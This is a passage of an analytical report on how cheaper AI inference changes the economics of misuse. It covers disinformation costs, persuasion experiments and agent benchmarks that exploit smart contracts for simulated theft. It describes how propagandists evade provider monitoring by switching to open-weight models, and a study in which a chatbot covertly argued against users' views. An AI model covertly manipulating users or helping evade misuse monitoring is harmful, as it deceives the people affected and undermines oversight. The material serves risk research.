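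The gap arises mainly because Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale, while Roodman and Bye follow only the cheapest one that reaches a given score. An attacker can choose the cheapest model that works, so Roodman and Bye's faster rate is more relevant to misuse. But the model has to work in practice as well as on a test. Zhu found signs consistent with leaked test questions in six of nine benchmarks, and excluding those six made the estimated price decline much slower under two of three statistical methods. Zhu also couldn't establish that the cost of a completed task had fallen, but this is weak evidence against a fall because the calculation applies token counts from mid-2026 to all earlier months.

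Businesses seem to be paying less. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that the effective price firms paid per token fell 41% between March and early September, according to data from the expense-management company Ramp. The drop may reflect firms switching to cheaper models as well as price cuts.

*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices fell during 2026 while the cost of renting graphics processors rose. People who run open-weight models on rented machines to avoid a provider's safeguards don't benefit when OpenAI accepts a lower margin, and higher rental costs cancel some of what they save through better models and software.

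### The dispute between Ord and Denain

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts that falling prices will make advanced reasoning affordable. His *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares two ways of improving a reasoning model. Developers can give it more reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct results, or more inference, which lets it reason for longer each time someone uses it. In OpenAI's published charts, 100 times as much inference raised the score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%. Ord estimates that the same improvement would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

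Such increases were affordable while this training was a tiny part of the total, but Ord thinks that stage is nearly over. Most further gains would then have to come from longer reasoning, which costs more each time the model is used.

Ord applied the argument to agents in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, using a chart from METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete. Ord divided the cost of running an agent by the time a human engineer would need for the same task. At their most economical, agents cost between $0.40 and $40 per hour of human work, compared with $120 for the engineer. They cost much more near the limit of their abilities. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 per hour on tasks of an hour and a half, or $525 per attempt. It succeeded only half the time, so each success cost $1,050. Ord warns that the figures for OpenAI's models were estimates and may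 be several times too high.

In a reply for Epoch AI, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain accepts that new and harder tasks often need long reasoning, which must be paid for at each use. But Ord's analysis covers models that were the best available when they came out, so it leaves out how much cheaper the same ability later becomes. Denain estimates that the cost of a given capability falls "very roughly" 5- to 10-fold per year.

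On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, roughly a ninefold drop. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold. At that rate, the cost would fall about fivefold in a year, which is at the bottom of Denain's range.

Denain also questions the 10,000-fold figure, which Ord read off a few charts from one company, and points out that better training algorithms could change it. But Denain has doubts about the price trend too, because models may need a minimum size to work well as agents, and distilled models tend to be more brittle in practice than their benchmark scores suggest.

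Ord is mostly concerned with what a new ability costs when it first appears, and Denain with what it costs later. Ord also writes that people would have to wait for prices to fall before using models for the longest tasks, which is close to Denain's point. Later measurements by Roodman and Bye support Denain on fixed capabilities, while the slower fall in flagship prices and the rising cost of running the best models support Ord. These costs would be a lasting burden on attackers only if they kept needing the newest abilities, for example because defenders keep improving. Attacks on old, unpatched software don't require new abilities, and they get cheaper every year.

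### A $50,000 task over three years

Denain imagines a task that costs $50,000 with the first AI able to do it. The table extends the example to three years and adds the rates from Zhu and from Roodman and Bye.

| Yearly fall in cost | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (Zhu) | $30,000 | $18,000 | $10,800 |
| 5-fold (Denain, low) | $10,000 | $2,000 | $400 |
| 10-fold (Denain, high) | $5,000 | $500 | $50 |
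| 13-fold (Roodman and Bye) | $3,850 | $296 | $23 |

At $50,000, companies, governments and well-funded criminal groups could pay for the task. At $500, many individuals could too. The price would fall that far in 1.8 years at the fastest rate in the table, 2.9 years at Denain's lower rate and nine years at Zhu's. Well-funded defenders have a head start until then. If the price falls fast at first and then more slowly, as Roodman and Bye found, more of the drop happens in the first year.

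The delay also affects open-weight models. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) argues that rapid growth in the computation used to run models would make open-weight models somewhat less important. Anyone can download the parameters, but few people can spend $50,000 each time they run the model. On Denain's figures, falling prices remove most of this protection within two or three years.

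These amounts cover only the model. If the operation also needs $50,000 for people and equipment, a tenfold yearly fall in the model's price cuts the total from $100,000 to $55,000 after one year, but only to $50,050 after three.

### Why cheaper tokens can raise total use

When tokens get cheaper, people use more of them. Some tasks that weren't worth the money become worthwhile, such as reading every scientific paper on a topic. People also let models reason for longer or make several attempts. Total spending can go either way, depending on how strongly use responds to the price. If the price falls by a factor of k, a simple model is:

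use grows by kᵉ, and spending changes by kᵉ⁻¹

Here e is the elasticity of demand, which measures the strength of that response. After a tenfold price cut, use grows 3.2-fold and spending falls by two thirds if the elasticity is 0.5. If it is 1.2, use grows almost 16-fold and spending rises by 58%. The Jevons paradox, first observed with coal, occurs only when the elasticity is above 1.

There is some evidence for such a strong response. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a whole benchmark stayed flat or rose even as the cost of any given score fell, because larger models and longer reasoning offset the savings. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed an estimate that the world's capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Capacity isn't the same as use, but companies are unlikely to build it unless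 they expect customers. Higher rents for graphics processors also suggest strong demand. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, instead sees falling token prices as a reason to doubt that demand is as strong as investors believed.

For misuse, the amount of use matters more than the amount spent, and use grows as prices fall at any elasticity above zero. Most of the growth will be legitimate, but it still makes misuse harder to find. A provider whose staff review a fixed number of conversations per day will cover a smaller share of conversations as traffic grows, unless automated checks get cheaper at a similar rate.

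## What cheaper text saves a disinformation campaign

None of the efficiency papers that warn of misuse estimated what false content costs to produce, but Musser (2023) had already modeled that cost in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*. The model covers influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion, and counts only the cost of writing short social media posts. It leaves out the accounts that publish the posts and the work of finding readers, and Musser notes that these may cost more than the writing.

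### Writers, reviewers and models

In Musser's model, people can write every post themselves, or a language model can draft posts for a person to approve, touch up or reject. Five numbers decide which is cheaper:

- **w** is the hourly wage. Job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations give a range of $1.41 to $9.53.
- **L** is the number of posts a person writes per hour, which the same reports put at 5 to 25.
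- **α** is how many times faster a person can review a draft than write a post. Musser takes a range of 2 to 10 from studies of programmers who use AI suggestions.
- **p** is the share of drafts that are usable.
- **IC** is the inference cost of one draft of about 40 tokens, between $0.0006 and $0.024 at 2023 prices.

A post by a human writer costs w/L. A usable post from a model and a reviewer costs:

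(w ÷ αL + IC) ÷ p

Dividing by p works as it does in cost per success.

Inference costs so little compared with wages that the two methods break even when p is roughly 1/α. If a person can review four drafts in the time it takes to write one post, using the model saves money when more than one draft in four is usable. Musser drew 10,000 random combinations from the ranges. The break-even point averaged 25%, and 95% of the results fell between 12% and 51%, so even a fairly unreliable model is worth using.

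If 75% of a language model's drafts are usable, a campaign of ten million posts would save about $3 million on average, or roughly two thirds of its writing costs. A highly reliable model could save up to 70%. The dollar figure is very uncertain, ranging from $430,000 to $9.4 million, mainly because little is known about wages and working speeds. A campaign of ten million posts is large but realistic. Musser estimates from Twitter's data on covert state activity, released between 2018 and 2021, that Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey each exceeded that number.

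### Ten times cheaper inference

The table applies the formula to the midpoints of Musser's ranges, which are a wage of $5.47, a writing speed of 15 posts per hour, a review speed six times that, and an inference cost of one cent per draft. In the rows with a reviewer, 75% of drafts are usable. In the last two rows, the operator publishes every draft unread.

| Method | People, per post | Inference, per post | Total, per post | Ten million posts |
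|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 36.5¢ | none | 36.5¢ | $3,650,000 |
| Model and reviewer | 8.1¢ | 1.3¢ | 9.4¢ | $944,000 |
| Same, inference 10 times cheaper | 8.1¢ | 0.1¢ | 8.2¢ | $824,000 |
| Model alone | none | 1.0¢ | 1.0¢ | $100,000 |
| Same, inference 10 times cheaper | none | 0.1¢ | 0.1¢ | $10,000 |

Replacing the writers with a model and a reviewer cuts the cost by 74%. Inference is only 14% of the remaining cost, so making it ten times cheaper saves just 13% of that remainder. Almost all the rest is the reviewer's wages, so a reviewer who worked twice as fast would save 43%.

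Musser's midpoint of one cent per draft is also far too high now. At the September 2026 price of OpenAI's small gpt-5.6-luna, 40 output tokens cost about $0.00005, one two-hundredth as much. Cheaper inference has already brought most of the saving it could bring to a campaign that reviews its drafts.

If no one reviews the posts, inference is the only cost of writing them, so a tenfold drop in its price cuts that cost by 90%. Musser thinks few operators would skip review if the quality of the posts mattered to them, but doing so could suit a campaign meant only to distract people.

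A reasoning model might still lower the cost by doing the reviewer's job. If a second model checked each draft for another cent, a usable post would cost 2.7 cents instead of 9.4. All of that would be inference, so further efficiency gains would reduce the cost of a post proportionally. This is an exception to the share rule, like the school's timetables, but how far it applies depends on whether a model can judge propaganda as well as a low-paid reviewer can.

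### Why monitoring deters so little

Musser also estimates how far a company that hosts a model can deter propagandists by closing their accounts, assuming that a worker needs between half an hour and two hours to get around each closure. If the only alternative were human writers, the company would have to detect about 4% of outputs to make propagandists give up a model whose drafts were usable 75% of the time.

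Once the propagandist can run an open-weight model instead, using the hosted one makes sense only as long as:

P × λ < (w ÷ αL + IC) × (p₁ − p₂) ÷ p₂

P is the cost of getting around one detection, λ is the chance of detection per output, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the hosted and open-weight models' outputs that are usable. If the models are equally good, the right-hand side is zero, and any monitoring is a reason to switch to the open-weight model. If the open-weight model is 90% as good, a detection rate of about 0.2% is enough to justify switching, so monitoring can add less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts before the campaign switches.

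Musser's sensitivity analysis gives a higher maximum, $740,000, for models that are usable 75% and 70% of the time. This seems inconsistent with the formula, which gives about $67,000 at the midpoint values. Even $740,000 is only about a quarter of the $3 million the propagandist saves by using a model.

In a summary for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, Musser expected propagandists to try hosted models first, because these were usually the best in 2023. A detection rate of about 1% might be enough to make them switch to open-weight models. In one of Musser's examples, an operator spends $600 on further training for an open-weight model and recovers the money after about 130,000 posts. Training a large model from scratch for $4.6 million would pay off only after about 410 million posts, so even governments have little reason to do it.

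### A botnet on ten old chips

Open-weight models of a given ability have become much smaller since then. In *Small models, big threats*, a position paper from the research organization RAND, Puri (2026) averaged six benchmark scores for each of more than 5,000 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The model size needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year. A 35% average is middling, since the best model on the list averaged 52%, and Puri acknowledges that benchmark scores can be deceptive.

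Puri then estimated how much computation it would take to repeat several well-known attacks with models of fewer than 30 billion parameters. The attacks included a theft by fraudulent email, fake nude images, voice-cloning fraud and the Brexit botnet. The botnet was a network of 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets in two weeks around Britain's referendum on leaving the EU. In the simulated version, a model wrote 50,000 to 100,000 posts of 50 to 100 tokens each over 15 to 30 days.

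Puri calculated each campaign's total by measuring the computation needed to produce a piece of text, an image or a stretch of speech on a V100, an Nvidia data-center chip from 2017, and multiplying by the number of pieces. The upper estimates include a further factor of ten for reasoning tokens and background research. Ten V100s could supply more computation than the upper estimate for any of the campaigns, and Puri notes that they could be bought on eBay for a few thousand dollars.

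Renting a model would be cheaper still. The largest version of the botnet needs 10 million output tokens, which would have cost $600 at the GPT-4 price that Musser used in 2023 and would cost $12 at gpt-5.6-luna's price in September 2026. With the tenfold allowance for reasoning, the cost falls from $6,000 to $120. That saving could matter to a hobbyist, but hardly to a government. The botnet also needed 13,000 accounts. Even at one cent each, they would cost $130, more than the text and reasoning together at the 2026 price.

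Puri's result shows that computation is no longer much of an obstacle to producing this kind of material. It doesn't show that small models could run the campaigns, which Puri says nobody has fully proved. The simulation covers single tasks, such as writing a post or cloning a sentence, but not managing accounts, avoiding detection or reacting to events. It also doesn't test whether anyone would believe the posts. Puri chose the botnet partly because people think it influenced the referendum, but the number of chips doesn't depend on whether anyone read the tweets.

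### What propagandists did with AI

Writing was probably not the main limit on large campaigns even before language models. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes Russia's Internet Research Agency around the 2016 US election. At its height, a team of 400 published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week, or about 2.5 per person. At five posts an hour, the rate of Musser's slowest writers, five people could write 1,000 posts in a 40-hour week. The agency's pieces included blogs, memes and fake personas, which take longer than a tweet, and the count may omit many comments. Still, the team probably spent most of its time on work other than writing. The agency posted through 470 pages, accounts and groups and reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook.

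The best evidence on what AI changes comes from DC Weekly, a website in a Russian influence operation that posed as an American news outlet. For *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues collected nearly everything the site had published. Until September 2023 it copied articles from other outlets, changing little more than the name of the source. On September 20 it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles with a political slant. The date is clear because the published text sometimes included the model's notes, such as one describing the article's cynical tone about the US government and NATO.

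After DC Weekly switched to using a language model, it published 2.4 times as many articles per day as in its busiest earlier period. It also covered a wider range of topics, since its operators could now translate Russian state media and give mainstream reports a partisan slant. Wack and colleagues showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine from before or after the switch. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the article's main claim, with no significant difference between them. Readers found the site equally credible whichever set they saw.

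This is a before-and-after comparison of a single site, and the operators may have changed other things at the same time. Wack and colleagues don't know what the site cost to run. But the site used to copy its material, which costs almost nothing, so AI can't have saved it much in writers' wages. The site gained more material, on more subjects, that a search engine could no longer trace to an original.

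DC Weekly's greatest successes came from more than a dozen carefully invented stories, not from volume. One said that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated that story on social media. The rewritten articles probably served mainly to make the site look like a real newspaper, while a wider network of social media accounts and foreign outlets spread the pro-Russian stories.

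The leaked notes also suggest that nobody read every article before it went online. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) also reports leaked prompts in propaganda from an AI-driven influence campaign. If operators often skip this review, their costs are closer to those in the last two rows of the table than to those in the middle rows. They also risk exposure, because the leaked notes gave researchers some of their best evidence of how DC Weekly worked.

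Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in a different paper also titled *Generative Propaganda*, studied people who make political content in India and people who work against propaganda in India and Taiwan. They found that deception was not the main reason for using AI. Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations. AI saved them effort in working across languages and formats, and it helped propagandists avoid detection. AI's language skills could be especially valuable to a foreign operation with few fluent writers.

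### The price of an audience

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated the cost of changing one voter's mind. In two survey experiments with 10,417 people, they found chatbots about as persuasive as real campaign material. They then spent $199.74 on advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat with a bot about politics, and got 55 conversations.

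Each conversation cost $3.68, of which $0.05 was inference. In the surveys, about five percentage points of the change in opinion remained after five weeks. That is one lasting change of mind for every 20 conversations, or $74 per persuaded voter. Inference, including any reasoning, accounts for at most $1 of this. If inference were ten times cheaper, the cost per persuaded voter would fall by 90 cents, to about $73.

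Paying people to take part lowered the cost per persuaded voter. It fell to $53 when the advertisement offered $1 for a chat, and it was $48 on Prolific, a website that recruits people for surveys. But few people can be recruited this way. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for around 5,500 changed votes, and only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the paid Meta advertisement wrote at least two messages to the bot.

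Chen and colleagues estimate that ordinary video advertisements cost $100 per persuaded voter, which makes chatbots look cheaper. The estimate assumes that only 1% of an advertisement's effect in a survey would survive in real life, the lowest answer from the 12 experts they asked. The median answer, 14%, would lower the cost to about $7. For chatbots, they assumed that the whole effect would survive. The comparison with advertisements is therefore shaky, but inference is a small share of the cost of a conversation either way.

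Spending in the 2026 US midterm elections also suggests that campaigns still have to pay for an audience when content becomes cheaper. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (Nieman Lab, November 2026) cites a count that puts this spending at more than 3,000 times its 2024 level. At the $50 per 1,000 views that campaign professionals quoted to Chen and colleagues, $187 million would buy about 3.7 billion views. The count covers the cost of showing the advertisements but not of making them, so it can't give production's exact share of the total. AI-generated advertisements also aren't necessarily false, and most covert campaigns can't buy advertising so openly. They have to build up accounts or get other people to spread their stories.

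In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a company that runs a popular chatbot could persuade its existing audience almost for free. They recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot service of their own. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

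The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion shifted answers by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The main reason for the difference seems to be that the chatbot had few chances to raise the subject. Although the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, only a third had seen the subject mentioned after five weeks. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics, but 40% still never saw it. A chatbot that pushed the subject harder would reach more people, but they would be more likely to notice the persuasion.

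### What reasoning could add

A propagandist can easily afford to have a model reason before it writes a post, since 1,000 reasoning tokens cost about a tenth of a cent at gpt-5.6-luna's price. It is much less clear that the reasoning would make the post more convincing.

None of these studies compared the same model with and without reasoning on human readers. The closest experiment is *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), in which AI agents tried to change each other's answers. Adding a reasoning model's thinking to its message raised its success rate by 21 percentage points on average, but meaningless padding or a repeated conclusion could work as well or better. Longer messages swayed the agents, but length is unlikely to help a social media post.

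Skill at reasoning doesn't seem to predict skill at persuasion either. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In the first of their two experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive model overall and Grok 4 the least, even though Grok 4 had scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on a very hard exam of knowledge and reasoning.

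*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, in which talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it. The most effective instruction was to give many facts and pieces of evidence, but it also made the models less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time under this instruction and 78% under the others. Telling a model to invent facts did not make it significantly more persuasive, so the inaccuracy may be a side effect of making so many claims.

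Tailoring arguments to the individual helped very little. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave models information about people's opinions, and in some tests their age, gender and politics, the average gain was less than half a percentage point. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) had reviewed three earlier studies and found no significant difference between targeted and untargeted messages. An agent that used a lot of computation to study each voter would probably waste most of it.

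Extra computation helped more when it was used to choose between replies. Hackenburg and colleagues had a small open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B, write at least twelve replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. The small model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 percentage points to about 9, at least matching an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This gain came from extra inference, though not from a chain of thought.

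The Meta experiment allows a rough estimate of the possible savings. Generating twelve replies per turn would raise the inference cost of a conversation from 5 cents to 60. If the lasting effect also rose by half, the cost per persuaded voter would fall from $74 to $56, and with inference ten times cheaper it would fall to $49. Cheaper inference would then save $7 per persuaded voter, compared with 90 cents at one reply per turn. The estimate leaves out the cost of the model that picks the replies and assumes that a larger immediate effect also lasts. Models that were already strong gained far less from the method, so $7 is probably near the upper end.

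Agents could also take over some tasks other than writing. DC Weekly's operators had a model score news articles for importance, probably to help decide which ones to rewrite. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) finds that small models playing fictional people keep a consistent character across different situations. A propagandist could use this to run many believable accounts, but the same consistency may help defenders recognize them. If agents also ran the accounts, the savings could be larger than any in Musser's model. None of these studies measured how many staff the agents would replace.

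### Whether the danger is overstated

Sceptics argue that false content was never scarce, so producing more of it changes little. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) noted a lack of evidence that large disinformation campaigns work, with or without AI, and suggested that their success may depend more on distribution than on the quality of the content. Musser cites research finding that exposure to influence operations has relatively small effects. Experience since then partly supports the sceptics. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) refers to analyses in which the harm to elections so far was more subtle than expected.

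The first reply is that models have improved. The chatbots that Chen and colleagues tested in 2025 were only as persuasive as campaign advertisements. In the 2026 experiments, newer models raised support for an immigration policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for a video by a human advocate. People may also act on what a chatbot tells them. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on whether British adults signed real petitions with their names and email addresses.

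These findings are a good reason to take persuasive chatbots seriously, but they come from people who had agreed to take part in a study. The field experiment by Velez and colleagues found a similarly strong effect once people were in a persuasive conversation, and almost none when the conversation had to start on its own. Joshua Kalla of Yale worked on that experiment and on both papers by Chen and colleagues, so the three studies are not fully independent. Their results are consistent, though, in that getting people to listen is the expensive part, and better models don't solve that problem.

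Experts see a larger risk from disinformation than the field evidence shows. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks, and false information ranked among the five most severe for the next five years. Assuming practical countermeasures were in place, the experts still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe, but false information was not one of them. The survey measures what experts expect, so it can't settle whether cheaper text changes anyone's vote.

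Some campaigns don't need to persuade anyone. They may want to bury real news or make a debate unusable, which only takes volume. Musser cites an estimate that people working for the Chinese government post about 448 million comments a year. At Musser's average cost of 44 cents per human-written post, that labor would be worth about $197 million. A model working alone could write as much for $4.5 million at one cent per post, or for about $22,000 at gpt-5.6-luna's output price. Cheap inference therefore greatly reduces what these campaigns spend on writing, but someone still has to keep the accounts running without the platforms noticing.

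The sceptics may also be too relaxed about small contests. *Tailored Truths* (2025), a study of personalized arguments and invented statistics, points out that more efficient inference makes AI persuasion cheaper, and that turnout in local council elections is only about 15%. A few votes can decide such a race. At $74 each, 100 votes would cost $7,400, which many individuals could afford. Only $100 of that would be inference, so even free reasoning would barely change who could afford the campaign.

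## Scanning 2,849 smart contracts for flaws

Cheaper reasoning could matter much more to a thief who searches software for flaws than to a propagandist, who also has to pay for accounts and an audience. Smart contracts are a good place to measure this effect. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain (a public ledger shared by many computers) that holds and pays out cryptocurrency without a person approving each payment. Anyone can copy the ledger and attack the copy, so researchers can calculate how many dollars a thief would have taken.

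In November 2025 an attacker took more than $120 million from Balancer, a service for trading cryptocurrencies. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) cites a security firm's report of signs that a language model assisted in the theft.

### SCONE-bench

In December 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues published SCONE-bench, which measures how much money AI agents can steal from smart contracts. The project came from Anthropic's fellowship program and MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. The benchmark contains 405 contracts that attackers robbed between 2020 and 2025. For each one, the test software recreates the blockchain as it stood at a chosen moment and gives an agent the contract's source code, programming tools and up to 60 minutes. The agent must find a flaw and write a program that exploits it to take money. The score is the amount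 taken, valued at the exchange rate on the day of the real theft.

Ten models had eight attempts at each of the 405 contracts. Together they exploited 207, taking $550.1 million in simulated money. Some models may have reproduced attacks from their training data, because people often publish accounts of such thefts. Xiao and colleagues therefore did a second count, using only the 34 contracts that attackers robbed after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of them, for up to $4.6 million.

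Two contracts account for 92% of that sum, which leaves about $370,000 for the other 17. On the most valuable one, Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million and GPT-5 took $1.12 million, although a success rate would count the two results as equal. A flaw's value depended mainly on how much money the contract held at the time and had almost no correlation with the complexity of the code, so a simple flaw can be worth as much as a difficult one.

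The benchmark can't show whether this kind of theft is profitable, because every contract in it has a flaw. A real thief would also spend money searching contracts that have none.

### The scan of new contracts

To measure profit, Xiao and colleagues tested contracts with no known flaws. Developers had put 9.4 million contracts on the Binance Smart Chain blockchain between April and October 2025. The researchers kept the 2,849 that ran a tradable token, had at least one trade in September, had published source code, and had at least $1,000 on exchanges that thieves could take. They ran GPT-5 once on each contract, again in simulation, and it found two previously unknown flaws.

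The table gives the result, and then the same result with inference ten times cheaper.

| | Actual scan | Inference 10 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Model cost, whole scan | $3,476 | $348 |
| Model cost per contract | $1.22 | $0.12 |
| Model cost per flaw found | $1,738 | $174 |
| Revenue per flaw | $1,847 | $1,847 |
| Profit per flaw | $109 | $1,673 |

With inference as the only cost, profit grows 15-fold, because revenue had barely covered that cost before.

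Cheaper inference also makes contracts with less money on exchanges worth searching. A flaw has to yield $1,738 on average to pay for the search at the original price, but only $174 at a tenth of that price. About 20,650 contracts met all the other conditions but had less than $1,000 on exchanges. Scanning them would have cost about $25,200 at GPT-5's price and would cost $2,520 at a tenth of it. If flaws were as common there as in the 2,849 contracts, the scan would find 14 or 15.

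The only cost these figures include is running the model. The profit was $218, or less than eight cents per contract, so even a small extra cost per contract would have turned it into a loss. Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, built a similar agent and allowed $3 per contract for infrastructure. At that rate, the scan would have cost about $12,000 and lost $8,300. Inference would have been 29% of the cost, and even if it had been ten times cheaper, the scan would have lost $5,200. The $3 looks generous for an hour or less of computer time, but someone also has to build and supervise the agent.

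### How much two finds can show

If a scan of this size finds two flaws on average, it will find one or none about 41% of the time by chance. The uncertainty about the average is even larger, since a standard 95% interval around a count of two runs from 0.24 to 7.2. The true cost per flaw could therefore be anywhere from about $480 to $14,400.

The revenue is just as uncertain. One flaw was worth about $2,500 and the other about $1,200, so without the larger one the scan would have lost about $2,300. The larger flaw could have yielded nearly $19,000 in June, when there was more money to take. The choice of model also mattered, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 found two flaws worth the same total but cost more to run than GPT-5, and a scan costing 7% more than GPT-5's would have lost money.

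The $109 is therefore a poor guide to what the next thief would earn. If inference were ten times cheaper, the conclusion that scanning is profitable would be stronger, because the smaller flaw alone would have covered the model bill more than three times over.

There is better evidence that the flaws were real. Four days after the agent found the smaller one, an attacker who had discovered it independently used it to take about $1,000. In the other case, an anonymous volunteer withdrew the money and returned it to its owners.

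### Fewer tokens per exploit

Xiao and colleagues expect the cost of finding each flaw to fall for two reasons besides lower token prices. Thieves can learn to skip contracts unlikely to have a profitable flaw, and newer models need fewer tokens for each exploit. Across four generations of Claude, released within about six months, the median number of tokens per successful exploit fell by 70.2%, so the same number of tokens now yields about 3.4 times as many exploits. A chart caption in the same work puts the fall at 65.8%, which would mean about 2.9 times as many.

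This measurement covers only successful attempts. In the scan of new contracts, 2,847 of the 2,849 runs found nothing, so shortening the successful runs would have saved almost nothing. The scan would become 3.4 times cheaper only if newer models also stopped sooner on contracts they can't exploit, which Xiao and colleagues did not report.

Token use doesn't always fall with newer models, either. The news site The Decoder reported that Claude Sonnet 5, at its highest setting, used about 40% more output tokens per task than Sonnet 4.6 on a general set of tests. The cost per task nearly doubled, from about $1.20 to $2.29.

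Switching to a cheaper model can save more than waiting for a more efficient one. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on real thefts from smart contracts and scored them by the share of the original attacker's profit they took. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42.3% at $4.45 per contract, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36.6% at $0.37, a twelfth of the price. That test gave the agents the flaw's location. When they had to find the flaw themselves, DeepSeek's model identified 22.6% of flaws at $0.05 per contract and GPT-5.5 identified 37.5% at $1.30. DeepSeek's cost per flaw identified was therefore about a sixteenth of GPT-5.5's.

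Not every cheap model did as well. Kimi K2.6 cost $0.11 per contract in the first test but scored 3.6%. All the contracts had flaws, so the comparison doesn't show how often a cheap model would raise false alarms on sound ones.

### Small targets

The scan fits an argument that Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, had made earlier that year. For a criminal who wants money, they write the value of an attack as:

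value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding and exploiting the flaw

Programs with fewer users are easier to break into, but the effort required doesn't fall in proportion to the number of users. If each victim is worth 50 cents, an attack on a program with ten million users brings in up to $5 million, and an attack on one with 10,000 users brings in up to $5,000. An attacker who has to spend $20,000 on an expert's time to find a flaw could profit only from the larger program, while one who can find a flaw with a model for $500 could profit from both. Honest researchers have also had little reason to examine unpopular programs, so many easy flaws probably remain in them.

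Carlini and colleagues tested this on 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the source code, at a cost of $270, and reported flaws in 54 extensions. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 19, three of them severe, which works out to $90 per severe flaw. Companies with millions of users paid an average reward of $501 for reports of a similar kind of flaw, and a flaw in an extension with a few hundred users would be worth much less. Carlini and colleagues concluded that such attacks didn't pay yet but would as models became cheaper.

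The $270 excludes the work of checking 54 reports. If each took 20 minutes at $30 an hour, checking would cost $540, twice as much as running the model. Inference would then be a third of the total, and making it ten times cheaper would cut the total by only 30%. For smart contracts, the simulation provides the check, because the agent can see whether the money arrived. Exploiting the flaw also gives the agent the money directly, whereas someone who breaks into a browser extension still has to find a way to profit from each user. The argument about small targets is therefore strongest for smart contracts, and for other software it depends on models taking over the rest of the work.

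Carlini and colleagues expect language models to raise attackers' profit per victim. In half a million old emails from the energy company Enron, a conventional search tool found about 300 passwords for $1.50, but almost a third of its reports were wrong. A language model found more than 600 for $60 to $100, and fewer than 5% of its reports were wrong. Finding private information suitable for blackmail took a stronger model, and searching the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars. Few criminals would have spent that much on unsorted email in 2025, but more might at a tenth of the price.

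Xiao and colleagues also expect attackers to search obscure software of every kind as costs fall. Their results support the earlier argument, but not fully independently, because Nicholas Carlini worked on both projects. Neither project accounts for competition among thieves. If many people scan the same contracts, only the first to exploit a flaw gets the money, so the average thief may earn little even as more owners lose money.

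### The Wiz and Irregular tests

Two security companies, Wiz and Irregular, provide a much more dramatic comparison. Goldman (2026), in *AI has made hacking cheap. That changes everything for business*, reported that their agents did work for under $50 in model costs that would usually cost close to $100,000. The companies' own account, *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, shows what went into the comparison.

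The companies built ten websites, each with a flaw modeled on a real case. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all three solved the same nine. Six cost less than $1 per success and three cost between $1 and $10, so one success on each of the nine cost at most $36 in total.

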